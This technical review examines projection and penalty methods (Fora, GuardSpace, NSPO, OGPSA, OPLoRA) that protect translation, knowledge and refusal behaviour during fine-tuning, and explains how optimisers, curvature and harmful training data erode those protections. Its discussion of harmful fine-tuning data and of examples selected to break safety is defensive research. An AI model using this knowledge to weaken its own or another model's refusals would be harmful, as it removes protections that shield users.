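Zhou and Xie argue that the largest singular directions reflect everything a model has learned, and that translation may depend on other directions. Fora estimates directions from the capability itself. It runs unlabelled inputs through the model, collects each layer's activations as the rows of a matrix X, and takes the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX/N, where N is the number of tokens. These are the directions along which the activations are largest on average.

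Their experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They first gave it a clear capability to protect by training it on 5,000 translation or mathematics examples. They then fine-tuned every linear layer on a new task, in three settings:

- learning COGS, which asks for a formal representation of a sentence's meaning, while protecting translation between English and Chinese;
- learning GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while protecting translation;
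- learning translation while protecting GSM8K.

They measured translation by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct translation a higher probability. A perplexity of 4.35 corresponds to choosing among 4.35 equally likely tokens. They also used chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a correct translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The results are averages over five runs:

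| Method | COGS accuracy (%) | Translation perplexity | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Translation perplexity | New translation, chrF | Protected GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 4.35 | – | 4.35 | – | 49.70 |
| No protection | 99.00 | 4.74 | 46.13 | 4.40 | 0.396 | 47.43 |
| Matching old outputs | 92.12 | 4.39 | 46.07 | 4.34 | 0.395 | 48.28 |
| Weight directions | 98.92 | 4.86 | 46.46 | 4.42 | 0.395 | 47.05 |
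| Activation directions | 98.64 | 4.39 | 46.66 | 4.35 | 0.390 | 48.84 |
| Fora | 98.68 | 4.39 | 46.87 | 4.35 | 0.390 | 48.84 |

In the COGS setting, Fora kept perplexity at 4.39, while projection based on weight directions let it rise to 4.86, which is worse than with no protection, at nearly the same accuracy on the new task. In the third setting, GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.9 points with Fora and 2.3 points with unprotected fine-tuning, a difference of about 19 correct answers on the 1,319-problem test. The second setting is a weak test of protection because unprotected fine-tuning did hardly any damage there.

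The rows for weight directions and activation directions form the ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a method to isolate its effect. Both use the same output projection and trainable matrix, and neither has Fora's rescaling term. The intended difference is the source of the protected input directions. Activation directions did better in all three settings. The individual COGS runs are more convincing evidence of this than the averages. Perplexity varied between runs by about 0.2, but in each of the five pairs, activation directions lowered it by 0.40 to 0.52 compared with weight directions.

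The comparison changes the number of directions as well as their source, replacing 100 weight directions with 16 activation directions. The difference in number probably matters little, because GSM8K accuracy stayed between 48.6% and 49.0% when Zhou and Xie varied the number of activation directions from 4 to 64 in the third setting. A low-rank version of the COGS experiment also supports their conclusion. OPLoRA ended with the same translation perplexity as plain LoRA, 4.54, while the low-rank version of Fora ended at 4.38. But CorDA, which uses activations only to choose the adapter's starting point, also reached 4.38, so the hard projection may not be necessary.

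These results show that Fora's directions protect better than the largest weight directions, but not that they are specific to translation or mathematics. XᵀX/N is computed without subtracting the average activation, so its first eigenvector may largely reflect a component that all text shares. Four directions worked about as well as 64, which also fits that explanation.

The practical gain in translation was also small. Unprotected training on COGS lowered chrF only from 0.413 to 0.405, and with Fora it was 0.414. Judging by perplexity, Fora kept the model's probabilities closer to the original ones, but most of that difference did not appear in the model's translations.

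Fora's rescaling term, U₂DV₂ᵀ, gives the model some freedom to adjust on protected inputs. It adds a trainable number to each of the smaller singular values of W, and the projection away from Q does not apply to it. The full method therefore does not guarantee exact preservation, even for inputs inside the protected subspace. The term did not improve retention, and it raised the new-task score by at most 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. When Zhou and Xie trained the term alone on another set of word problems, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.7%. Without the term, the method is simpler and has a stronger guarantee.

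### Null spaces for refusals and for general ability

If X now holds the reference activations as columns, its null space is spanned by the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero. The projection P onto these directions satisfies PX = 0, so a projected update doesn't change the layer's outputs on the reference data. Niu and colleagues note that measured eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so NSPO treats every eigenvalue up to 0.0005 as zero. Since XXᵀ is a sum over tokens, duplicating the reference data would double every eigenvalue and could shrink the null space without adding information. The cut-off is therefore best interpreted together with the size of the reference set.

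GuardSpace first multiplies W by the XXᵀ of one set of harmful prompts and decomposes the product. This ranks the components of W by how strongly the prompts activate them. GuardSpace freezes the highest-ranking components and builds the trainable adapter from the 128 lowest. It then computes P from a second set of harmful prompts and applies P to the adapter throughout training.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 training examples from GSM8K, replacing up to 20% of them with harmful examples. Their harmful score is the share of replies to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. The original model had a harmful score of 4.4% and a GSM8K accuracy of 13.0%. AsFT, the main comparison, uses a penalty instead of a projection.

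| Method | Harmful score, clean data (%) | 10% harmful data (%) | 20% harmful data (%) | GSM8K accuracy, 10% harmful data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 23.8 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 |

With 10% harmful data, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 26.0%. On clean data, the two methods were about equally safe. GuardSpace's large safety advantage therefore applies when a customer's data contain harmful examples, a harder case than the harmless adaptation in the refusal example.

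The projection provides nearly all of the protection. The harmful score was 52.0% without the projection and 5.2% without the special starting point. Computing the projection from more prompts lowered the score from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4.4% with 220, but only to 3.6% with 520. This is consistent with the smallest sample failing to cover important activation directions.

The protection also carried over to another kind of harm. In a separate test, Zhang, Yang and colleagues computed P from toxic prompts about gender, nationality and religion, then tested the model on prompts about disability. After fine-tuning, the harmful score was 0.59%, the same as before, compared with 34.41% for plain LoRA.

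Keeping updates in the null space of harmful prompts seems to protect much more than refusal. After training on film reviews, plain LoRA lowered the average score on the MMLU knowledge test from 46.07 to 42.50, while GuardSpace kept it at 45.79, even though P came only from harmful prompts. This is probably because harmful prompts are also ordinary English, so protecting all their activation directions protects much of what the model uses for other text. The result bears on the dispute over whether safety has a subspace of its own. It is still unclear whether the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, because the paper gives only three example replies to such questions.

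NSPO uses a null-space projection during reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those with higher safety scores. Such training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Niu and colleagues remove this penalty, because the original model is less safe, and rely on the projection to protect general ability. As with OGPSA's projected gradients, a small enough step doesn't worsen the training objective, which here is safety.

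They report that NSPO beat other methods on seven safety benchmarks with almost no loss on seven general ones, using 40% of a public safety dataset. They say the projection preserves general capabilities, but their equation supports a narrower claim about the reference inputs. Because NSPO removes the usual penalty, nothing restrains the model's behaviour on inputs outside the span of those reference inputs.

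### Penalties in place of a hard constraint

A soft penalty discourages a change without forbidding it. For protected input directions Q, training could minimise

$$L_{\text{new}}(W+\Delta W) + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W Q\rVert^2$$

where λ sets how costly it is to move in the protected subspace. Very large values of λ approach a projection.

With a moderate λ, a protected direction can still change substantially if the new task's loss depends strongly on it. Suppose w is the change along one protected direction, the new loss is ½h(w − 1)², and the penalty is ½λw². A larger h makes the new loss rise more steeply as w moves away from 1. The total loss is smallest at w = h/(h + λ), so with λ = 9, w is 0.1 when h = 1 and 0.5 when h = 9. A hard projection keeps w at zero in both cases.

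AsFT uses a different penalty. It takes the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model as the direction of safety, and penalises the part of each update that is orthogonal to that direction. It needs both sets of weights but no reference prompts. AsFT's harmful score rose from 2.4% to 20.8% as the share of harmful data rose from zero to 20%, while GuardSpace's never exceeded 3.6%. This fits the expectation that a hard constraint holds better than a penalty as harmful data increases, though the two methods also protect different directions. Rotation-preserving fine-tuning also uses a soft penalty, which discourages rotation instead of forbidding it.

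A penalty has an advantage over a projection when the developer is unsure which directions to protect. If a protected direction turns out not to matter for the capability, a penalty still lets fine-tuning use it for the new task, though less freely, whereas a projection blocks it completely.

### What protection costs the new task

As with SPF, each protected direction blocks training in one of the 4,096 dimensions of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Fora's 16 input directions and 100 output directions would together block the trainable part T from only 2.8% of such a matrix. Restricting updates to a null space with 100 dimensions would leave only 2.4% of the matrix trainable.

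These percentages can be misleading because activations are not spread evenly over the input dimensions. How much protection hinders learning the new task depends on how much of that task's inputs lies in the protected subspace. If 99% of an input's squared length lies there, a projected step changes the output for that input by only 1% as much as an unprojected step would. Training can compensate with a larger weight change, but the smallest one that produces a given output change is ten times as large as without protection. A larger weight change also magnifies any error from an incomplete basis, so a strict constraint can make the remaining gaps in the protection more harmful.

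In Fora, protecting mathematics while the model learned translation slightly lowered the translation chrF score, from 0.396 to 0.390. Zhou and Xie attribute this to activation directions that the two abilities share.

Protecting more capabilities leaves less room for new learning. After GPM had learned five dissimilar image datasets, 78% of the gradient space was closed to further updates. Its average accuracy was still 91.2%, close to the 91.5% of joint training, but Saha and colleagues note that the model can learn nothing new once the whole space is closed. Similar tasks fill the space more slowly because they add fewer new directions.

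To protect two sets of directions at once, Zhou and Xie propose projecting with I − [Q₁ Q₂][Q₁ Q₂]ᵀ. This matrix is a projection only if the directions in Q₁ are orthogonal to those in Q₂. If both sets consist of the same single direction q, the formula gives I − 2qqᵀ, which reverses the component along q without shrinking it. GPM avoids this by removing the stored directions from new activations before it adds any. A developer who wants to keep translation, refusals and helpful answers to suspicious-sounding questions would need to do the same. Every direction added for one of these abilities is then unavailable for learning the new task.

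## Checking that updates stayed out of the protected directions

A developer can check whether updates stayed out of the protected directions using only those directions and the weights before and after training. The check is worth making because a method can remove the protected directions from every gradient exactly and still move the weights along them, usually because the optimiser alters the gradient afterwards.

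### Measuring leakage

Let Δ be the change in a layer's weights over the whole of training, and let Π be the projection onto the protected subspace. The leakage is

$$\frac{\lVert \Pi\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Leakage is 0 if the change stayed entirely outside the protected subspace and 1 if it lies entirely inside. For a method that protects input directions Q, such as GPM, ΠΔ is ΔWQQᵀ.

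Xiong and Xie use a squared version to audit OPLoRA:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\lVert U_kU_k^\top \Delta W\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2}$$

OPLoRA measured ρₖ on one matrix in the first layer of Llama-2-7B. With 128 protected directions, ρ₁₂₈ was 0.003, and ρₖ was below 0.000014 for k ≤ 64. The method's formula implies exactly zero, but the paper computed the singular directions with a fast approximate method. Nearly all the leakage came from directions 65 to 128, presumably because the approximation is least accurate for the last directions it finds.

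This measure covers only half of OPLoRA's promise, because it ignores the input directions. Suppose the protected input and output directions are both (1, 0), and training adds

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every output of ΔW is a multiple of (0, 1), so ρ₁ is zero, but the layer's response to the protected input has still changed by (0, 1). A full audit of OPLoRA must therefore also include ‖ΔWVₖ‖.

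Leakage is a share of the total change, so a small value can accompany substantial damage when that change is large. It helps to also report ‖ΠΔ‖ or the relative change in the layer's outputs on reference inputs, ‖ΔWX‖/‖WX‖. The audit also has to include parameters that the method never projects, such as the embeddings and normalisation layers in the scheme from *Towards Continual Learning* (2026).

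### What an unprotected update would show

On average, a random update in n dimensions has a share d/n of its squared length in any fixed d-dimensional subspace. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that when d is large, almost every random update is close to this average. For 128 directions out of 4,096, the expected squared leakage is 3.1%, so OPLoRA's 0.3% is about a tenth of the random value. For 64 directions, OPLoRA's leakage is less than a thousandth of the random value.

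When a method protects very few directions, a random update leaks very little into them. OGPSA protects two directions among seven billion, so the expected squared leakage from a random update is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a leakage of roughly 0.0017%. Even a measured leakage of 0.1%, which a developer might consider negligible, would be about 60 times what a random update gives.

Real updates follow the directions of a layer's inputs, which overlap between tasks, so an unprotected run can leak far more into protected directions estimated from activations than the d/n expected from a random update. The best comparison is therefore the same fine-tuning without the projection. If that run's leakage is just as low, the projection had little to remove.

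### Adam can undo the projection

The first-order guarantee assumes that the weights move along the projected gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m, the momentum) and one of its square (v). The step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where the hats mark a correction for the averages' starting at zero, and ϵ is a tiny constant. On the first step, m̂ is the gradient and v̂ its square, so each entry becomes approximately +1 or −1 before Adam multiplies by −η.

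In the earlier example with p = (3, 4), the projected gradient was (3.2, −2.4), and its inner product with p is 9.6 − 9.6 = 0. Adam turns it into (1, −1), and the inner product becomes 3 − 4 = −1. The leakage is 14%, and the protected loss rises by η to first order. The unprojected gradient, (2, −4), also becomes (1, −1), so the projection made no difference to this step. Even so, the squared leakage is only 2%, below the 50% expected of a random direction in two dimensions. The step would therefore have passed a comparison with random updates, although a comparison with the unprotected run would have revealed the problem.

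The same thing can happen on a large scale when a method such as OGPSA projects all the weights together. Orthogonality then requires only that the positive and negative contributions from different layers cancel. Adam rescales each weight's update by that weight's gradient history, so the contributions can stop cancelling.

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) gives evidence that this matters in practice. It notes that the reported results for earlier projection methods used only plain gradient descent. When its researchers passed GPM's projected gradients to Adam in a reinforcement-learning experiment with three games, the agents forgot catastrophically. Their remedy, Adam-GP, projects Adam's output just before changing the weights. In the two-dimensional example, this turns (1, −1) into (1.12, −0.84), which is orthogonal to p again.

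*Towards Continual Learning* compares two methods that apply the projection last. The first gives Adam the full gradient and projects the resulting step. The second gives Adam the projected gradient, takes the step, and then projects the total change in the weights since a reference point. Both keep weight changes out of the protected directions. According to the paper, though, the second method's steps have the wrong scale because Adam bases their sizes only on projected gradients.

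The first option also has a drawback, because projecting a rescaled step can make it raise the new task's loss. Suppose the protected direction is p = (1, 2) and the new task's gradient is (1, 10). Adam's first step uses (1, 1), and projection leaves (0.4, −0.2). Stepping against this direction raises the new task's loss by 1.6η to first order. If Adam receives the projected gradient instead and its output is projected again, the final direction is (−1.2, 0.6), and the loss falls by 4.8η to first order. Projecting both before and after Adam always gives a first step that lowers the new task's loss, unless the projected gradient is zero.

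### When rescaling and projection use different geometries

Natural gradient descent raises a similar problem. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) combined natural gradient descent with OGD on 15 tasks of scrambled digits. Average forgetting was 58.7 points, compared with 4.2 for ordinary OGD. At the end of training, accuracy on the first task was 5.4%, compared with 38.9% with ordinary OGD.

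Yadav and colleagues conclude that the naive combination has problems but do not establish the cause. One likely cause is that OGD keeps each step orthogonal to the output gradient ∇f, whereas ONG stores F⁻¹∇f and keeps each step orthogonal to that instead. ONG's leakage into the stored directions is zero by construction, but its steps can still change the old outputs because they need not be orthogonal to ∇f.

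Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, use the Fisher matrix for both rescaling and projection, so both steps define orthogonality the same way. They report strong results on five standard benchmarks, all small image-classification tasks.

### Weight decay, old momentum and adapters

Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step. AdamW does this by subtracting ηλW, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Projecting the gradient does not affect that term. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, a thousand steps shrink every matrix, and therefore its outputs for protected inputs, by about 0.1%. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by only 1%, that is a noticeable part of the total. Xiong and Xie set weight decay to zero, as do Sun and colleagues. To keep weight decay, a developer could shrink the weights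 towards their original values instead of towards zero. This only scales down the accumulated change, so it adds no leakage if there was none before.

Momentum causes leakage when the protected directions change. If the basis stays fixed and every gradient is projected before it enters the momentum average, the average has no component in the protected directions. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) makes this argument for its own projection method, but acknowledges that Adam's rescaling and finite step sizes still leave a residue. The method's scores showed that it remained effective with weight decay on, but those scores don't measure leakage.

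After a refresh, the momentum still contains gradients that the method projected with the old basis. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) calculates the effect. Projecting only the new gradient and projecting the whole updated average give results that differ by

$$-\beta\,\Pi m$$

where β is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. The difference is zero only if the old momentum has no component in the new protected subspace. At the common setting of β = 0.9, 59% of the old momentum remains after five steps and 4% after 30. OGPSA's preference training refreshed its basis every five steps, so with Adam at that setting, old momentum would never have time to fade between refreshes. The paper reports that projecting only what enters the momentum, and leaving v alone, captured 83% of the effect of a full correction at no cost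 to new learning.

Adapters leak when a method projects their two factors separately. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values A₀. Suppose the developer projects every gradient of A away from the protected inputs Q. The change in A then has no protected component, but A₀ still does, and the adapter's effect on protected inputs is

$$\Delta W Q = BAQ = BA_0Q$$

The leakage stops being zero as soon as B moves. Because A₀ is random, the leakage will typically be close to the value expected by chance, which makes the mistake easy to recognise. OPLoRA avoids this mistake by projecting the product BA. Projecting A₀ once before training would also work, as long as Adam's rescaling does not put the protected component back.

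### The claim that curvature defeats projection

Springer and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that even when fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to the directions safety depends on, the curvature of the new task's loss bends its path towards them. In their abstract, they list null-space projections among the defences that fail for this reason.

They treat a capability such as refusing harmful requests as a skill, and measure it by the average log-probability that the model gives to good answers. They assume that the original model already gives ideal answers, so that the gradient of this measure is zero. For a small weight change, the loss of skill is then approximately

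$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F is the Fisher matrix computed on prompts for that skill. Its largest eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change does the most damage, and the d largest span the sensitive subspace. Let P be the projection onto it, and let g be the gradient of the new task. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
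2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start of training, Pg is close to zero.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The vector F^{1/2}P∇g g has length at least γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace.

They then follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After training time t, which corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights have moved by

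$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

Here θ* denotes the original weights, and g and ∇g are evaluated there. The first term lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the second does not, so the drift into that subspace grows as t². The loss of skill is quadratic in this drift, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the loss of skill by 16. The paper offers this as an explanation for safety failures that look sudden.

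Training can move weights in a protected direction even when the first gradient is orthogonal to it. This happens in a model with two weights, a and b, that both start at zero, where the protected loss is 5a² and the new task's loss is −b − ab. The first gradient is (0, −1), which is orthogonal to the sensitive direction (1, 0). But the gradient's first entry is −b, so training pushes a upwards as b grows. After a short time t, b is about t and a is about t²/2, so the protected loss is about 1.25t⁴.

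The drift theorem correctly describes this process, but the proof of the quartic law has a gap. It subtracts a remainder of order t³, which can exceed t⁴ for small t. The gap matters because another effect can cancel the damage. If the protected loss is changed to 5(a + ½b²)² and the new task's loss to −b + ab, all three conditions still hold, but a drifts to about −t²/2 while ½b² grows to about t²/2. The two cancel, so no t⁴ loss appears. An appendix that allows the sensitive subspace to rotate adds the requirement that the coupling outweigh the rotation, but its proof leaves the same remainder.

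### What a fixed projection leaves open

The drift theorem describes training without a projection. If a method instead applies one fixed projection to the actual weight change at every step, after Adam and weight decay, then no step moves the weights within the protected subspace. Their total displacement there is therefore zero, however strongly the new task's loss curves towards the subspace. In the first two-weight example, a never moves and the protected loss remains zero.

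Projecting updates out of the protected subspace removes the mechanism in the theorem but not every source of damage. Directions outside the subspace may still have curvature, and the quadratic approximation gets worse as the weights move further. The sensitive directions can also rotate. If the protected loss is 5(a + ½b²)², the sensitive direction starts at (1, 0) and becomes (1, b) as b changes. A fixed projection holds a at zero while b grows to t, so the protected loss reaches 1.25t⁴. That is the same increase as in the unprojected run in the first example, even though the leakage is exactly zero.

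In discussing their second condition, Springer and colleagues concede that a projection fails because of curvature unless it keeps tracking the sensitive subspace. Their objection therefore applies to methods that estimate the protected directions once and never update them. It is weaker against methods that keep ΔWx = 0 for the reference inputs in every layer, because that guarantee doesn't depend on step size.

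They did not train any model with a projection, even in the appendices, so their claim about null-space defences rests on theory alone. GuardSpace is some evidence against that claim, since it used the same null space throughout training and still preserved refusals when some of the customer's data was harmful.

### What the overlap experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested a different prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm when the weight change overlaps with sensitive directions. For each weight matrix, they compressed the entries to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection R, then estimated a Fisher matrix from gradients on 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the first condition requires. But a matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues whatever the model, so part of this pattern comes from the method.

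For each fine-tuned model, they then calculated an overlap score from the weight change, written as one long vector:

$$\mathrm{OS} = (R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))$$

Unlike leakage, this score weights each direction by its sensitivity and doesn't divide by the size of the update, so a longer step in the same direction scores higher. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average harmfulness ratings:

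| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
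| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the harmful answers, while the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples did nearly as much damage as the bad advice, but their overlap was not clearly different from that of ordinary data. The mathematics examples are also hard to reconcile with the score, because they made Qwen almost as harmful as the selected Alpaca examples did.

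With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable, or its restricted updates may increase the curvature coupling. The result limits the score's practical value, since LoRA is a common way to customise a model. The paper also states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's harmfulness rating was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

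These checks don't test the t² drift or the t⁴ law. Testing them would require ratings at several points during training and an estimate of γ, which the paper describes as too computationally demanding. The overlap score also requires the finished weight change, so developers can use it as a warning before deployment but not before training.

### Refreshing the basis

If the sensitive directions rotate, the remedy is to estimate them again during training. In the last two-weight example, estimating the direction at N equally spaced points, including the start, reduces the protected loss at a given value of b by a factor of N², so ten estimates leave a hundredth of the protected loss that a single estimate would.

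Sun and colleagues varied how often OGPSA refreshed its basis on Qwen2.5-7B. Before safety training, the model scored 3.33 on SimpleQA and 64.33 on IFEval. They trained it either on written refusals, for roughly 230 steps, or on pairs of better and worse answers, for roughly 80:

| Basis refreshed | Refusals: SimpleQA | Refusals: IFEval | Pairs: SimpleQA | Pairs: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | – | – | 3.49 | 59.89 |
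| Every 5 steps | 3.68 | 61.92 | 3.35 | 63.40 |
| Every 10 steps | – | – | 2.91 | 61.92 |
| Every 15 steps | 3.56 | 64.14 | – | – |
| Every 30 steps | 3.61 | 63.03 | – | – |
| Never | 1.02 | 58.04 | 1.50 | 60.81 |
| No projection | 0.79 | 57.30 | 1.57 | 63.22 |

When the model was trained on refusals, a basis estimated only once gave almost no protection on SimpleQA, as had happened with training on answer pairs. Refreshing the basis every 30 steps, for about eight estimates in total, was enough to recover the whole drop in score. IFEval showed the same pattern for training on refusals, but not for training on answer pairs, where unprotected training did little damage and refreshing every two steps gave the lowest score.

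These results fit the idea that the directions rotate, but there is another possible explanation. OGPSA draws a new batch of reference examples at every refresh, so a run with eight refreshes also uses eight batches. The extra batches may help because a single batch gives a poor estimate of the directions. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could keep drawing new batches but compute every gradient at the original weights. If that worked as well as real refreshing, the benefit would come from the extra data.

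Refreshing the basis also changes how to audit the constraint. Each step avoids the basis in use at the time, but the total change may overlap with any of them. In the two-weight example with rotation, suppose b grows by 0.1 before the refresh and by 0.1 after it. The two changes are (0, 0.1) and (−0.01, 0.1), each orthogonal to the direction protected at the time. Their sum, (−0.01, 0.2), has a leakage of 5% into the first direction, even though the method worked correctly. The developer therefore has to save the weights and the basis at every refresh and measure leakage separately for each interval between refreshes.

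## Testing whether the protected directions carry the capability

Zero leakage doesn't show that translation or refusal depends on the protected directions. To find out, a developer can run the same fine-tuning three times: with the chosen directions protected, with an equal number of random directions protected (the random-direction control), and with no protection. Each run needs scores for both the protected capability and the new task.

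Suppose the insurance firm's model starts with a translation score of 90 and a summarising score of 40. These invented results show three ways the test could turn out, with the translation score first in each cell:

| Run | The directions matter | Any directions would do | The model learned less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70, 80 | 70, 80 | 70, 80 |
| Random directions | 71, 80 | 87, 79 | 71, 80 |
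| Chosen directions | 88, 79 | 88, 79 | 88, 55 |

The chosen directions preserve translation equally well in every column. In the middle column, random directions do almost as well, so the choice made little difference. In the last column, translation may have survived only because the model learned so little about summarising. The firm could check this by stopping the unprotected run when its summarising score reaches 55, then testing translation.

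### What the random directions should match

Two sets with the same number of directions can restrict training very differently. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 16 random directions hold on average 0.4% of an activation's squared length, while the 16 main activation directions may hold most of it. If protecting the main directions preserves translation better, that could be because activations for all text lie largely along them. With only two directions, as in OGPSA, protecting random ones would be practically the same as protecting none.

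A stricter control uses directions from unrelated data. Sun and colleagues in effect ran this control by replacing OGPSA's reference data with mathematics problems, and the protection of factual knowledge hardly changed. Fora's ablation compared activation directions with weight directions, but not with random ones.

By contrast, a random control is hard to beat when a method leaves very few directions free. If the method's null space has 100 of 4,096 dimensions, restricting updates to a random subspace of that size also blocks almost 98% of the possible directions. This may reduce forgetting simply by keeping the model close to where it started. A single random subspace can also perform unusually well or badly, so the control needs several draws.

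### Looking for safety in weight changes

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used random controls to test whether any linear subspace holds safety and little else. They studied five open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

Like AsFT, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for safety in the difference in weights between an aligned model and its base model. They decomposed this difference for each weight matrix and used the k largest output directions as the columns of U, which gave the projection P = UUᵀ.

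They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. For each resulting weight change Δ, they calculated the energy-kept ratio, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², which is the squared leakage of an unprotected update. The ratio grew in proportion to k and was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and for two random controls. One control used k randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment change, and the other used directions from a random matrix. Harmful updates therefore didn't concentrate in the main alignment directions.

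An update can have little energy in a direction and still change behaviour a lot through it. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore kept only PΔ, added it to the aligned model and tested the result. These are the scores when they kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on school mathematics, and harmfulness is another model's rating of replies to harmful requests, from 1 to 5:

| Model | Measure | Before | Whole update | Main directions | Random singular directions | Random-matrix directions |
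|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy (%) | 47 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy (%) | 61 | 72 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy (%) | 74 | 81 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy (%) | 13 | 36 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
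| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy (%) | 20 | 30 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The main directions usually preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the main directions has a strong effect, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally.

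The smallest Qwen model fits this conclusion well. Its main directions preserved 43% of the gain in accuracy and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random sets preserved about 20% of each. Llama-2-7B fits less well. Its main directions preserved 40% of the gain in accuracy and 36% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random sets preserved 30% and 10%. This suggests that the main directions are somewhat selective for harmfulness, but the accuracy gain was only ten points and was rounded to whole points, which is too coarse to be sure.

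The researchers also took subspaces from their own safety tuning, which trained the base models only on safe answers. The two Llama models tuned this way had harmfulness ratings of 3.41 and 3.54, worse than the 2.80 and 1.74 of the developers' aligned versions. Because this tuning made the models only slightly safer, its weight changes are a poor place to look for a safety subspace.

### Removing the candidate directions

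Ponkshe and colleagues next mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the candidate directions from the finished update, leaving Δ − PΔ. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together as k grew. If the harmful effects were concentrated in those directions, harmfulness would have fallen faster. Removing the main directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

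The paper shows the results of this removal in graphs. Its tables for the same experiment are labeled as the opposite operation, keeping PΔ, and their scores rise with k, as expected if PΔ were kept. In Qwen2.5-3B, the whole mixed update raised accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. With the main half of the directions, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness 1.69. With a random half, accuracy was 64% and harmfulness 1.57 to 1.62. In Llama-2-7B, the choice of half made almost no difference, with accuracy at 25% or 26% and harmfulness between 2.09 and 2.15 in all three versions.

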